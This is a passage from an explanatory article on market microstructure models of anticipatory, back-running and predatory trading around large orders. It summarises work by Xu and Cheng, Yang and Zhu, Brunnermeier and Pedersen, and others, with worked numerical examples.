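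p₂ = p₀ + μ₁y₁ + μ₂y₂

If μ₂ is larger than μ₁, every share of demand that the anticipator moves from round two to round one reduces the large order's total effect on the price. The large trader then wants the anticipator to trade aggressively, which requires a good forecast. With a perfect forecast, μ₁ and μ₂ are equal when θ₁ is one half. When there is less fast noise than that, μ₁ is larger under a perfect forecast, and forecast error raises the large trader's profit until the two weights are equal, after which more error lowers it.

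The anticipator can also earn more when its own forecast is worse. Xu and Cheng found that this happens when both ratios are fairly small, because the large trader responds by placing bigger orders, which gives the anticipator more to front-run. With θ₁ at 0.05, the anticipator makes slightly more with a signal-noise ratio of 1.42 than with a perfect forecast.

### Who pays for it

The market maker breaks even on average, so the noise traders' average losses equal the combined average profits of the large trader and the anticipator. The table gives each group's average profit, calculated from the paper's formulas, in units of σᵥσ₂, which is $20,000 in the share example.

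| Case | Large trader | Anticipator | Slow noise traders | Fast noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anticipator | 0.500 | none | −0.500 | 0 |
| θ₁ = 1, perfect forecast | 0.685 | 0.150 | −0.431 | −0.404 |
| θ₁ = 0.05, perfect forecast | 0.408 | 0.023 | −0.323 | −0.108 |
| θ₁ = 0.05, θz = 1.42 | 0.500 | 0.023 | −0.455 | −0.068 |

When fast noise is plentiful, the anticipator's presence leaves everyone better off except the fast noise traders. The large trader gains 0.185, the anticipator gains 0.150, and slow noise traders lose 0.069 less. These gains total 0.404, which is the amount fast noise traders lose. Without the anticipator, fast noise traders lose nothing on average because they trade at a price that contains no private information. When the anticipator trades, some of the orders arriving alongside theirs reflect what the large trader knows, and the market maker charges everyone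 in round one for that risk.

The liquidity that the anticipator supplies to the large trader is therefore not free. The anticipator buys shares in round one, at a price that fast noise traders help keep low, and sells them in round two.

When fast noise is scarce, the large trader loses 0.092 and fast noise traders lose 0.108. The anticipator collects only 0.023 of this total, and the remaining 0.177 goes to slow noise traders, whose losses fall by more than a third. Xu and Cheng (2023) explain in *The Effects of High-Frequency Anticipatory Trading* that early trading reveals some of the information sooner, so later orders move the price less. If small, uninformed investors trade slowly, someone who cares mainly about them might welcome an anticipator that a large informed trader would rather avoid.

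Prices also become more accurate earlier, but their final accuracy is the same as in Kyle's market. Half of the initial variance in v remains after round two, because the anticipator adds no information of its own.

All this assumes that fast noise traders keep trading at a loss, and the model does not explain why they would. With θ₁ at 1, they have no reason to wait for round two, because a noise order for 1,000 shares moves the price against itself by 8.1 cents in round one and 8.6 cents in round two. With θ₁ at 0.05, the same order moves the price by 43 cents in round one and 6.5 cents in round two, so anyone able to wait would.

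With a perfect forecast, noise traders pay more to trade in round one whenever θ₁ is below about 0.91. If they could choose their round, they would leave round one, which would lower θ₁ further and raise costs for those who stayed. This would continue until θ₁ fell below 0.155 and the large trader was losing too. So when θ₁ is between 0.155 and 0.91, the large trader's gain depends on noise traders who cannot wait or do not notice the extra cost of trading early.

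### Why another model finds only harm

Li (2014), in *Essays on Market Microstructure and High Frequency Trading*, also extended Kyle's model and reached a much bleaker conclusion. Li's front-runners all see the same noisy signal about incoming order flow, but the faster ones trade first. Together they effectively tax normal-speed traders, making the market less liquid and prices less informative. The damage is greater when the front-runners' speeds differ more, and in general it persists even if there are infinitely many of them.

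Xu and Cheng attribute the disagreement to Li's assumptions that there is no fast noise and that market makers apply the same price impact in both rounds, without reconsidering what the orders reveal.

A much simpler market than Li's shows how such a tax can arise. Suppose one front-runner perfectly forecasts the total order flow from slow traders, w = i + u₂. The market maker raises the price by λ for every share of net buying in either round. The front-runner buys x shares at p₀ + λx in round one and sells them in round two. Net order flow in round two is therefore w − x, so the price ends at p₀ + λw, just as it would have without the front-runner. The front-runner's profit is λx(w − x), which it maximizes by buying half of w.

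Nobody else trades in round one, so this profit comes out of the market maker's revenue. To break even over the two rounds, the market maker has to charge everyone a higher λ. In equilibrium, λ is 29% higher than in Kyle's market, and the large trader's expected profit is 0.387 instead of 0.5, in the same units as before. The front-runner makes 0.258. Slow noise traders lose 0.645, more than in Kyle's market, whereas in Xu and Cheng's model they lose less than in Kyle's.

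In this simple market, the harm depends on both assumptions. If the market maker keeps the stale rule but there are fast noise traders, it can recover some of its losses from them, and the large trader gains once θ₁ exceeds one half. If the market maker instead updates its estimate of v properly, the harm disappears even without fast noise.

Xu and Cheng's own variant shows why updating has this effect. The anticipator forecasts the total order flow i + u₂, as Li's front-runners do, but the market maker prices as in the main model. If the forecast is perfect, the anticipator's sales shrink all of round two's order flow by a known fraction. The market maker can therefore calculate i + u₂ exactly, so the final price is the same as in Kyle's market and the large trader neither gains nor loses. If the forecast is imperfect, its errors mix into the order flow and help hide the large order.

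Xu and Cheng conclude that this kind of anticipator always benefits the large trader, though the benefit is zero when the forecast is perfect and modest otherwise. When both ratios equal 1, the large trader makes about 6% more than without an anticipator, compared with 29% more when the anticipator forecasts only the large order.

Which model fits better probably depends on how far ahead the anticipator trades. In a race lasting a fraction of a millisecond, few noise orders arrive and many quotes are out of date, so Li's assumptions look reasonable. An anticipator that spots an execution schedule several minutes ahead gives market makers plenty of time to revise prices, and it will have other orders to hide among. The two models also differ on small, slow, uninformed orders, which should become cheaper to execute in Xu and Cheng's market and more expensive in Li's.

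Li found that less frequent trading would reduce the harm, but randomizing the execution sequence could increase it if the interval is short. A second model in the dissertation, with many rounds of trading, suggests that some traders can protect themselves. As trading becomes continuous, the front-runners profit only from noise traders who don't spread their orders over time.

### How much depends on the assumptions

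Real markets contain many anticipators, and competition between them changes the threshold. Suppose that J identical anticipators all have perfect forecasts and all must unwind in round two. Solving the two-round model again for this case shows that the large trader gains only if

θ₁ > [√(9 + J(J + 2)) − 3] / (J + 2)

With one anticipator, this gives the original 0.155. The value rises to 0.28 with two, 0.38 with three and 0.70 with ten, and approaches 1 as more are added. Each anticipator buys less when others compete, but together they buy more, so their total can exceed half the order. When θ₁ is 1, ten anticipators buy 82% of the order in advance. With very many, almost the whole order shows up in round one, and the large trader has only fast noise to hide its trades.

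However, adding anticipators can increase the large trader's expected profit. With θ₁ at 1, it rises from 0.685 with one anticipator to 0.707 with two, then falls to 0.594 with ten, which is still above the baseline of 0.5.

*Trading Large Orders in the Presence of Multiple High-Frequency Anticipatory Traders* (Xu and Cheng, 2024) models up to ten anticipators and a large trader who places two orders. Each anticipator sees the first order with its own independent error and trades ahead of the second. The same pattern holds here, and when fast noise is plentiful, round-trippers help the large trader even if they see the first order perfectly. When fast noise is scarce, they help only if the standard deviation of their errors is more than twice that of the noise accompanying the first order, which Xu and Cheng consider almost impossible. *Mean Field Game of High-Frequency Anticipatory Trading*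 (Cheng, Wang and Xu, 2024) models a large crowd of anticipators instead of a handful. If they dislike holding inventory, they too buy ahead of each of the large trader's purchases and then sell while that purchase is being made.

A more doubtful assumption is that everyone already knows the parameters. The market maker must know how much fast noise there is, how good the forecast is and how the anticipator will use it. If it did not know that the anticipator existed, it would leave the price at p₀ in round one. An anticipator with a perfect forecast would buy half the order at that price, and a large trader who knew this would double its order and its profit. The market maker would lose an average of σᵥσ₂ each time, or $20,000 in the share example. It would presumably notice before long, but until then the thresholds would not apply, and the large trader would gain however little fast noise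 there was.

The large trader can't observe θ₁ either, though it could make a rough guess. If noise orders arrive at a steady rate, θ₁ is the time between the anticipator's purchase and the start of the large order, divided by the time the large order takes. For an order that takes 84 minutes, the average in Beason and Wahal's data, the anticipator would need a head start of about 13 minutes to reach the threshold of 0.155. A head start of one second gives a ratio of 0.0002. This conversion is crude, because in the model the whole order executes at once and the large trader can't change it after seeing the price in round one. But it suggests that the fastest anticipators, if they forecast well, are the most likely to do harm.

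Compulsory unwinding is the most important assumption. Xu and Cheng's 2024 paper shows that it is equivalent to giving the anticipator an unlimited dislike of holding inventory. Some trading firms do have to end each day, or even each minute, with almost no position, but the rule is odd for an anticipator with a perfect forecast. If it knows i and how the large trader chooses its orders, it can also work out v. In the example with θ₁ at 1, it sells 7,600 shares at $51.50 when it could have known they were worth $53, and so gives up about $11,400. That is more than the $6,700 it earns from the round trip, so an anticipator free to keep its position would have good reason not to sell.

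## Anticipators who keep their position, and randomised orders as a defence

The second model by Xu and Cheng leaves the decision to sell to the anticipator. Events run as before, except that in round two the anticipator can sell, do nothing or buy more. It then pays a penalty on whatever position it has left, so it maximises the expected value of

x₁(v − p₁) + x₂(v − p₂) − γ(x₁ + x₂)²

where x₁ and x₂ are its purchases in the two rounds and a negative number means a sale. The coefficient γ measures its inventory aversion, or how much it dislikes ending with a position. A firm might have little capital or a rule against holding shares overnight. The penalty could also be the cost of selling the shares later. If each share sold lowers the price by γ, a leftover position of X shares fetches v − γX apiece, and the firm loses γX² in total.

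Dividing γ by σᵥ/σ₂ gives a unit-free penalty Γ. In the $50 share example, Γ = 1 means selling the leftover shares moves the price by $0.20 per 1,000 shares, so a position of 10,000 shares costs $20,000. Price impact in Kyle's one-round market was $0.10 per 1,000 shares, which corresponds to Γ = 0.5. An infinite penalty makes unwinding compulsory again.

*Fast and Slow Optimal Trading with Exogenous Information* (Cont, Micheli and Neuman, 2022) models a game between a high-frequency trader and a slower institution. It represents the high-frequency trader's constraints as periodic end-of-day limits on inventory, instead of a smooth penalty.

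### What makes an anticipator sell

Suppose the anticipator has bought x₁ shares ahead of a large purchase. Let G be the gap it expects between v and the round-two price if it places no further order. Its best order in round two is then

x₂ = (G − 2γx₁) / (2(μ₂ + γ))

where μ₂ is the price impact of order flow in that round. A large G is a reason to keep buying, because the shares are still cheap. The term 2γx₁ is what the penalty adds to the cost of one more share, given the position already built up. The anticipator sells if this cost is larger than G.

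Xu and Cheng solved the model numerically for fast-noise ratios up to 1. For each ratio, the anticipator is always a small informed trader at low penalties and always a round-tripper at high ones. At penalties in between, an anticipator with an accurate forecast has a good enough idea of v to keep buying, while one with a poor forecast is too unsure of v to hold a large position. More fast noise makes round-tripping more likely, because the anticipator can build a larger position cheaply in round one and then has more to unload.

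The anticipator's profit before the penalty has two parts:

(x₁ + x₂)(v − p₁) + (−x₂)(p₂ − p₁)

The anticipator's profit has two parts. The first is profit from holding, which it earns on the shares it keeps. The second is profit from impact, which it earns by selling after the large order has raised the price. If it buys more in round two instead, the second part is usually negative, because those shares cost more than the round-one price, p₁.

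The table gives average results for the $50 share, calculated from the paper's equations with θ₁ and θz both equal to 1. Purchases and sales are shown as percentages of the order the anticipator expects.

| Penalty Γ | Round one | Round two | Large trader's profit | Anticipator's profit from holding | Anticipator's profit from impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anticipator | none | none | $10,000 | none | none |
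| 0 | buys 73% | buys 21% | $7,500 | $9,100 | −$2,100 |
| 0.5 | buys 40% | sells 12% | $9,900 | $5,000 | $400 |
| 1 | buys 34% | sells 18% | $10,900 | $3,300 | $1,000 |
| Unlimited | buys 26% | sells 26% | $12,900 | none | $2,000 |

An anticipator without a penalty takes a quarter of the large trader's profit. It pushes the price up in both rounds and never provides any shares. Xu and Cheng found that a small informed trader harms the large trader in every case they examined.

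A round-tripper doesn't necessarily help the large trader, however. When Γ is 0.2, the anticipator already sells about 2% of the expected order in round two, but the large trader still loses 13% of its profit. The large trader roughly breaks even when Γ is 0.5, which would describe an anticipator that doesn't particularly dislike inventory but must sell its leftover shares soon afterwards in a market as deep as Kyle's. When Γ is 1, the large trader gains, even though the anticipator still makes most of its money by holding shares.

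### Where a stricter limit backfires

Xu and Cheng suggest that regulators could restrict traders' intraday positions, which would push anticipators towards round-tripping. Every increase in the penalty helps the large trader in the table, but an increase may not help when fast noise is scarce.

With θ₁ = 0.01, a fairly accurate forecast (θz = 0.1) and Γ = 2, the anticipator buys about 6% of the expected order in each round, and the large trader loses 18% of its profit. If the anticipator has to unwind completely, it buys 11% in round one and sells it all in round two, and the large trader loses 27% of its profit. An anticipator that cannot keep shares can profit only from the price rise, so it buys more in advance, when there are few other orders to hide what it knows. Xu and Cheng found that a higher penalty can reduce the large trader's profit whenever θ₁ is below about 0.073 and the forecast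 is not too noisy. A regulator would therefore need to know how much fast noise there was before deciding that position limits would help.

A limit on one asset may also have little effect on trading in another. Xu and Cheng considered an anticipator that foresees an order in one stock and also trades a second, correlated stock. In the second stock it always acts as a small informed trader, however averse it is to holding inventory. No large order is coming there to raise the price and absorb its shares, so a higher inventory penalty only makes it trade less.

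When fast noise is plentiful and the forecast is accurate, raising the penalty slightly from zero increases the anticipator's trading profit, because its losses from forecast errors fall by more than its income from holding does.

Slow noise traders are better off with an anticipator of either type. They lose $10,000 on average without one, and between $8,600 and $9,300 in the cases in the table. They lose least with the small informed trader, which does the most damage to the large trader. As in the compulsory-unwinding model, they benefit because early trading has already revealed some of the information by the time their orders arrive.

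Prices also reflect the value sooner. Xu and Cheng report that the early price is generally more accurate when the forecast is better and the penalty is higher, though there are exceptions for the penalty. In the cases in the table, round one removes about 16% of the initial variance in v when there is no penalty and only 9% when the anticipator must unwind.

### When the forecast is nearly perfect

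As fast noise disappears, the anticipator gives up trading early and trades only alongside the large order, as a back-runner does. The model then reduces to a single round, in which the anticipator buys β shares for every share it expects the large trader to buy. With no penalty, Xu and Cheng's condition for β simplifies to

θz(2β³ + 3β² + 2β) = 1

and the large trader's profit, as a fraction of its profit without an anticipator, is

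√(1 + β²θz) / (1 + β)

If the typical forecast error is 10,000 shares, β is 0.32 and the large trader keeps 80% of its profit. It keeps 49% if the error is 3,200 shares, and only 25% if the error is 1,000 shares. With an error of 1,000, each share the large trader orders causes the anticipator to order about three, so the large trader has to cut its own order drastically. The fraction of profit it keeps approaches zero as the error does.

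With a perfect forecast and little or no penalty, no equilibrium of this kind exists. Any order would reveal v to a rival who could exploit it fully, but if the large trader stayed out, prices would not react to orders, so it would want to trade. Xu and Cheng use a different equilibrium for this case, in which both traders know v from the start. With almost no fast noise, each makes about $4,700 in the share example. With θ₁ at 1, by the same equations, the large trader makes $2,900 and the anticipator, which can trade twice, makes about $14,500. Competition between the two informed traders also makes the final price more accurate. At most a third of the initial variance in v remains, compared with half in every other case.

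This substitute is a little artificial because the anticipator trades on v regardless of what the large trader orders, even though it is supposed to learn only from that order. That is why, when there is little fast noise, the large trader does better against an anticipator with a perfect forecast than against one whose forecast is very slightly wrong.

### Why one order should not be random

An obvious defence is for the large trader to add a random quantity to the order it would otherwise place. The total order would then be a less reliable guide to v, so the anticipator might learn less from forecasting it.

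Xu and Cheng allowed for this and found that it never pays when there is only one order. Given how the others behave, an order of i shares earns an expected

i(v − p₀) − λi²

where λ is the order's whole effect on the final price, including the effect of the anticipator's trades. This expression has a single best value of i. Adding a random quantity with variance s² leaves the first term unchanged on average and costs λs². If λ is $0.10 per 1,000 shares and the random part has a standard deviation of 5,000 shares, the average cost is $2,500.

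A large trader who could prove in advance that it would randomise its orders might still gain, because the anticipator would have reason to rely less on its forecast. But the anticipator cannot see whether an order contains noise, and once it became more cautious, the large trader would do better by leaving the noise out. The defence fails because the anticipator can work this out too.

### Why the first of two orders should be

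The large trader has more to protect if it will trade again, because anyone who could identify its first order could deduce the asset's value v and compete for the remaining profit, as in Kyle's market with two rounds.

*Back-Running* (Yang and Zhu, 2020) adds such rivals to the two-round market. After the first round, each back-runner sees the informed traders' total order from that round plus an independent error, then trades at the same time as they do in the second. Unlike a front-runner, it can't affect the price of the order it learns from.

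A firm could obtain the signal without seeing any institution's orders. If it handles the orders of small investors, who are the noise traders in the model, it can subtract those orders from the total and infer the rest.

With a single informed trader, the first order in equilibrium is

x₁ = β₁(v − p₀) + z

where z is random and has mean zero. Yang and Zhu credit the device to Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001), in *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades*, who studied company insiders required to disclose each trade after making it. An insider who traded predictably would reveal everything with the first disclosure, so it mixes noise into its orders. Huddart and colleagues found that its profit is still lower than in Kyle's model and that prices reflect its information sooner.

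The large trader recovers the cost of the noise in the second round. Suppose z leads it to buy 4,000 more shares than its information justifies. The price rises too far, and the back-runners overestimate v and buy too much. Only the large trader knows that part of its first order was random, so it can buy less in the second round, or even sell, at prices that its rivals have helped to inflate.

In equilibrium this gain exactly offsets the cost. Price impact is the same in both rounds, and for every extra share the large trader buys in the first, it buys one fewer in the second. Its total expected profit is the same whatever its first order, so it loses nothing by choosing that order at random. Without noise, the first order would be predictable, and the large trader could profit by deviating from it if the back-runner had a precise signal.

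The next table applies Yang and Zhu's formulas to the share example, with noise orders that have a standard deviation of about 7,100 shares in each round.

| Back-runners | Typical error in each signal | Noise added to first order | Large trader's profit | Profit of each back-runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | $12,400 | none |
| 1 | 0 shares | 1,100 shares | $9,150 | $2,610 |
| 10 | 0 shares | 4,300 shares | $9,630 | $80 |
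| 10 | 3,500 shares | 3,800 shares | $9,580 | $100 |
| 10 | 7,100 shares | 2,100 shares | $9,650 | $130 |

Randomising its orders limits the large trader's losses, but back-runners still cost it more than a fifth of its profit in every row of the table. When there are ten back-runners with perfect signals, the large trader's first order contains almost as much added noise as information.

Whether an institution should randomise its orders depends on how many back-runners there are and how much they know. With equal noise in both rounds and one back-runner, randomising is worthwhile only if the back-runner's typical error is below about 17% of the noise in one round. With ten back-runners, it is worthwhile until the error reaches about 1.2 times that noise. Yang and Zhu conclude that real institutions quite likely should randomise. They suggest that an institution could do so by varying the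 size, timing or speed of its trades.

### How a better signal can hurt a back-runner

In the last three rows of the table, each back-runner earns less when all ten have better signals. Yang and Zhu explain this as a balance between two effects. Better signals make back-runners stronger competitors in the second round, but also lead the large trader to add more noise. Every back-runner then trades partly on noise that only the large trader can recognise.

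The first back-runner to arrive takes a large share of the profit, and each later one adds less competition than the last. But the large trader's benefit from misled back-runners keeps growing with their number. When noise is equal in both rounds and back-runners' signals are already almost perfect, improving the signals further reduces back-runners' profits if there are at least four of them, and raises the large trader's profit if there are at least six.

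These results concern an improvement that all the back-runners share and everyone knows about. The harm comes from the large trader's response to the improvement, so the results do not imply that a single back-runner would want to discard a better signal that the large trader didn't know about.

The large trader can also do better against more back-runners. With perfect signals, its profit rises from $9,150 against one back-runner to $9,630 against ten, and approaches $10,000 as their number grows without limit. When signals are perfect but the large trader does not randomise, each additional back-runner makes it worse off. This case arises only when there are few back-runners and relatively little noise in the second round.

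### Several fast anticipators

Xu and Cheng combined these ideas in their 2024 paper. Up to ten anticipators see the first part of a split order and can trade both before and alongside the second part. Each anticipator either faces no inventory penalty or must unwind its position completely.

If no anticipator faces a penalty, they all act as small informed traders, and the large trader should randomise more, and over a wider range of forecast errors, than it would against back-runners. When fast noise is scarce, two fast anticipators with accurate forecasts can earn less than two back-runners would, because their early trades move the price against each other and the large trader adds more noise. The large trader can earn more against fast anticipators than against slow ones, provided it randomises in both cases. Better forecasts can also reduce profits with as few as two anticipators, whereas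 it takes four back-runners for this to happen.

Round-trippers give the large trader less reason to hide, because they sell to it when its second order arrives. If there are at most three anticipators, all of them round-trippers, and fast noise is plentiful, the large trader should not randomise, even when they see its first order perfectly. If there is a fourth round-tripper, or if even one of the anticipators is a small informed trader, not randomising is no longer guaranteed to be the best choice.

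Xu and Cheng turn this into a rule that the large trader should randomise whenever it faces more than three anticipators, but their results support the rule only when forecasts are reasonably good. If forecasts are poor enough, the large trader does not need to randomise, however many round-trippers it faces. Either version of the rule would be hard to follow, because the large trader would have to know how many anticipators there are and which of them unwind.

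In a mixed group, the large trader randomises less and usually earns more as the proportion of round-trippers rises. But when forecasts are very accurate, it earns more if the group has more small informed traders, because they lead it to randomise so much. Each small informed trader also prefers to have more round-trippers in the group, partly because they supply some of the shares it wants to buy in the final round.

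When fast noise becomes scarce, some anticipators switch to a third strategy. Suppose nine round-trippers and one anticipator without a penalty foresee a large purchase. The nine can profit only by buying early, and in such a thin market they quickly push the price up. The tenth then sells to them and buys later, alongside the large trader. Xu and Cheng call this trader an "inverse Round-Tripper". So even an anticipator that wants to own the shares may sell first. With still less fast noise, a market containing both types has no equilibrium of the kind Xu and Cheng studied.

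### Anticipators with information of their own

Anticipators in these models learn about v only from the large trader's orders. *Fast and slow informed trading* (Roşu, 2019) instead gives fast traders news about the asset's value just before slower traders receive it. The fast traders can foresee the slower traders' orders because both groups react to the same news. With nine fast traders, for example, their combined orders move the price by about 90% of what each piece of news justifies, which leaves little profit for slower traders.

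In Roşu's market, inventory aversion again determines what a fast trader does, but its behaviour changes abruptly at a threshold. Below the threshold, it keeps its whole position and buys a little less as its aversion increases. Above the threshold, it trades more aggressively on fresh news and then sells its shares to slower traders, which Roşu calls the "hot potato" effect. Xu and Cheng's anticipator changes more gradually, as the first table shows, because it has only two rounds, while Roşu's market has very many. Even a trader that sold just 1% of its position in each round would have less than 1% of an initial purchase left after 500 rounds, so it would lose almost all its profit from holding and would have to make its money from selling.

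Roşu's threshold falls towards zero as more traders react to the news. A firm might therefore unwind quickly even if it only slightly disliked holding shares, and doing so would reduce its average profit by no more than about half. This makes the round-tripper more plausible than it might seem from Xu and Cheng's high penalties, at least where many traders follow the same news.

In Roşu's model, slower traders benefit when a fast trader unwinds, because the fast trader's sales reduce their price impact. Unwinding makes matters worse in some of Xu and Cheng's cases, but those cases depend on a thin early round. Roşu's market has no thin early round, because its noise traders arrive at the same rate throughout.

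*Front-running dynamics* (Bernhardt and Taub, 2008) departs further from the original problem. Its speculator has private information about the asset and can also foresee liquidity trades, meaning noise traders' orders. The speculator resembles a dual trader, a broker that trades on its own account while handling small investors' orders. The orders it foresees are uninformed, so it can learn nothing about v from them, and adding noise to them would not protect any private information.

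Bernhardt and Taub show that when trading continues over time, liquidity traders lose if speculators can foresee their trades, whether there is one speculator or several. A speculator who knows what liquidity traders will do later can spread its own trades across the rounds and extract more profit. Because market makers break even, that profit comes from the liquidity traders. Earlier work had considered only one round of trading. It found that with a single speculator, average outcomes were the same whether or not it saw the liquidity trades, and that with several, dual trading helped the liquidity traders.

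Unlike in Kyle's market, order flow becomes predictable because buying tends to follow buying. Market makers allow for this by giving less weight to past order flow, so price changes remain unpredictable.

Foresight does not always benefit speculators as a group, though. In *How and when is dual trading irrelevant?*, Bernhardt and Taub later proved within a general model of speculative trading that dual trading reduces speculators' total expected profits unless they collectively handle all the liquidity trades and respond to them equally strongly. In either case, prices are as informative as they would be without dual trading.

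## Large orders that carry no information

A hedge fund has to sell when its lender demands repayment, and an index fund has to swap one holding for another on the date its rules set. Neither sale reflects private knowledge, so neither is evidence that the asset is worth less. The price may fall while buyers come forward, but it should recover afterwards.

A rival that foresees such a sale can profit from the recovery in two ways. It can buy from the large trader at the low price and wait, which helps the large trader. Or it can prey on the large trader by selling too, then buying back at a lower price. Harm here means a larger implementation shortfall. The examples below are sales, but purchases work the same way in reverse.

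### Selling alongside a forced seller

Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, worked out when rivals would choose to sell. Their market contains hedge funds, which can each hold only a limited number of shares, and long-term investors, who want a bigger discount for every extra share they hold and don't try to profit from price swings. The price is

p = μ − λ(S − X)

where μ is the asset's expected final value, S is the total number of shares and X is the number the hedge funds hold between them. Here λ is the discount that long-term investors want per share. No market maker interprets the orders, so λ stays the same whoever is selling and why.

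In their example, there are 40 shares with an expected final value of $140, and λ is $1. Two hedge funds hold 8 shares each and could hold up to 10. Long-term investors hold the other 24, so the price is $116. Then one fund runs into trouble:

1. The distressed fund starts selling all 8 of its shares. The other fund knows this and sells its own 8 at the same speed, so the price falls by $2 for every share the distressed fund sells.
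2. When both have finished, the price is $100.
3. The surviving fund buys 10 shares, the most it can hold, and the price climbs to $110.

The distressed fund gets an average of $108 a share. It would have got $112 by selling alone, so it loses $32 in total. The survivor gains the same $32 compared with keeping its 8 shares and buying two more after the sale. Long-term investors break even, because they buy shares on the way down and sell them back at the same prices on the way up.

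The survivor keeps selling below $110, even though it knows the price will return there. It sells its last share for about $101 and can buy it back for about $100.50, because the distressed fund is still pushing the price down. If the survivor could sell all its shares before the distressed fund started, the distressed fund would get only $104 a share on average and its loss would double to $64.

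Competition weakens predation, since each predator wants to buy back before the others do. Brunnermeier and Pedersen kept total holdings and capacity fixed, put a third of the funds in distress, and varied how many funds there were. With two predators, the price falls $3.33 below the level at which it settles, compared with $0.83 with six and $0.26 with eighteen. By their formulas, the sellers' average price is $112.20 against two predators and $113.50 against eighteen, compared with $113.30 if they could sell in secret. The sellers do slightly better against eighteen predators than they would selling in secret because the predators have some spare capacity and compete to use it. If the predators start close enough to their limits, the sellers do worse than they would in secret, however many predators there are.

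Predation disappears when funds have enough spare capacity. If one of three funds is in distress and all three were holding less than half of what they could, the other two start buying immediately, and the price rises throughout the sale. Brunnermeier and Pedersen doubt that funds would always keep so much in reserve. Idle capacity costs money, so funds would keep it only if they could sometimes use it in a crisis.

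Predation can also create more forced sellers, because the falling price may push other funds below the minimum wealth their lenders require. The best-known alleged case of predation involves Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. Business Week wrote that Goldman Sachs and other firms that dealt with the fund sold the same assets it needed to sell. Goldman admitted selling, but said it had acted honourably and had no confidential information.

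### Restraint among rivals who meet again

In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's market, two hedge funds that each expected to be in trouble one day would gain little by agreeing, perhaps tacitly, not to prey on each other. Predation only transfers money from one fund to the other, so if they took turns, their gains and losses would cancel out.

Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan (2007), in *Episodic Liquidity Crises*, gave traders a reason for restraint by adding a cost to trading quickly. As in Almgren and Chriss's model, selling has a permanent and a temporary effect on the price, but here the temporary effect depends on all traders' combined speed. A distressed trader must sell a block of shares by a deadline, and a rival who knows this must end with the position it started with.

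Both traders sell quickly at first, each trying to get ahead of the other, and the rival later switches to buying. In one example with strong permanent impact, by two-thirds of the way to the deadline the distressed trader has sold 48% of its block and the rival has sold shares equal to 44% of that block. In the remaining third, the rival buys back all the shares it sold while the distressed trader sells the other 52% of its block.

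The rival gains between half and four-fifths of what the distressed trader loses. The rest goes to the investors on the other side of their hurried trades. The two traders would therefore both do better in the long run if each held back when the other was in trouble.

The traders can sustain this only if they value future gains enough. Carlin and colleagues assume that once either trader preys on the other, both do so from then on. In the example above, if each trader is in distress half the time, restraint holds if a gain next period is worth at least 73% as much to them as the same gain now. If each is in distress only one period in ten, the threshold rises to 95%, because a trader who holds back waits longer for the other to return the favour.

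The traders must also need each other about equally. If one of them is rarely in distress, it has little to lose by ending the arrangement. When distress is uncommon for both, the safer trader must face it at least 50% to 80% as often as the other, depending on the market.

All this assumes that every order is the same size. The gain from preying on an order grows with the square of its size, but the future benefit of restraint does not depend on the size of today's order. Carlin and colleagues therefore describe an arrangement in which traders prey only on orders above some threshold size, and then return to restraint without retaliating.

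The threshold depends on the ratio of the future benefit of sparing every order to the gain from preying once on an order of one standard deviation. If order sizes follow a bell curve, no threshold works unless this ratio is at least 4.7. At that minimum, restraint covers orders up to 1.37 standard deviations, and about one order in six is larger. If the ratio is 10, the threshold rises to 3.1 standard deviations, and only about one order in 570 is larger. The market would then seem liquid nearly all the time, but liquidity would fail for the largest orders, when traders need it most.

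Traders who meet in several markets find restraint easier because they have more to lose from a breach. Restraint breaks down less often, but when it does, it breaks down in all of those markets at once.

Carlin and colleagues cite a New York Times report on Citigroup as evidence that such understandings exist. In August 2004, the bank sold €11 billion of European government bonds within minutes and, according to rivals, bought some back at lower prices less than an hour later. The trades were not illegal, but rivals complained that the bank had broken an unspoken agreement not to flood the market. The complaint fits a theory of repeated dealing, but a single complaint is weak evidence for it.

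A pension fund that trades only occasionally gets no protection from this arrangement. The insiders can prey on it or charge it for handling the order, and the fund would pay up to what it would lose to predation. Restraint also requires each trader to know who is in distress and who preyed on whom, which is more plausible among a few bond dealers than on an anonymous exchange.

### Whether to announce the order

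Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer published their theory of "sunshine trading" in 1991. As Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2016) summarise it in *Liquidity, resiliency and market quality around predictable trades*, a large trader without private information can get a better price by announcing its order publicly, because the announcement attracts professional liquidity suppliers and investors who happen to want the other side of the trade.

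An announcement can also change what the market maker believes. Suppose half the variance of noise orders in the $50 share example comes from funds that can prove they have no private information. If they announce their orders, the market maker fills them without moving the price, and the funds' average loss falls from $5,000 to zero. But the informed trader can no longer hide among their orders. Price impact for everyone else rises from $0.10 to $0.14 per 1,000 shares, so the remaining noise traders lose about $7,100 on average instead of $5,000.

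Unlike real buyers, Kyle's market maker can absorb any quantity. Brunnermeier and Pedersen concluded that announcing a sale helps if the traders who hear about it have enough spare capacity, but otherwise invites predation. They also thought that news of a forced sale does less damage if it reaches many traders rather than a few, because many will compete.

*Liquidation in the Face of Adversity* (Schöneborn and Schied, 2009) studies a seller with a short deadline whose competitors have longer to trade. The competitors may buy from the seller or sell alongside it, depending on how many there are, how much extra time they have and what kind of impact trades have on the price. For example, they may buy when the impact is mostly temporary. The seller should announce the sale if it expects them to buy, but may do better to keep quiet if it expects them to sell.

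Some funds prefer secrecy. When a Vanguard fund changed the index it tracked, Vanguard told investors it would not disclose the exact timing, to protect the fund from "harmful front-running".

### How quickly the price recovers

Bessembinder and colleagues focused on resilience, which is how quickly the price recovers from an order's temporary impact.

Suppose a pension fund has to sell 100,000 shares of a $20 stock in the second of two trading periods. Every 10,000 shares sold immediately lowers the price by 2 cents, of which half a cent is permanent and 1.5 cents is temporary. If nobody else trades, the fund sells at $19.80.

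Now an anticipator sells 40,000 shares in the first period, which takes the price to $19.92. It buys back 20,000 in the second period, while the fund is selling, and the other 20,000 in the third.

The anticipator's purchases reduce net selling to 80,000 shares, and this remaining selling lowers the price by another 16 cents. If the temporary impact lasts, the price is still $19.92 when the fund starts to sell, and the fund gets $19.76. If the temporary impact has faded, the price has recovered to $19.98 and the fund gets $19.82.

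The anticipator makes the same trades in both cases and makes money each time. Its purchases during the order save the fund 4 cents a share either way. Its early sales cost the fund 8 cents a share if their price impact lasts and 2 cents if it fades. In general, the fund gains if the anticipator buys back a larger share of its early sales during the order than the share of their impact that remains.

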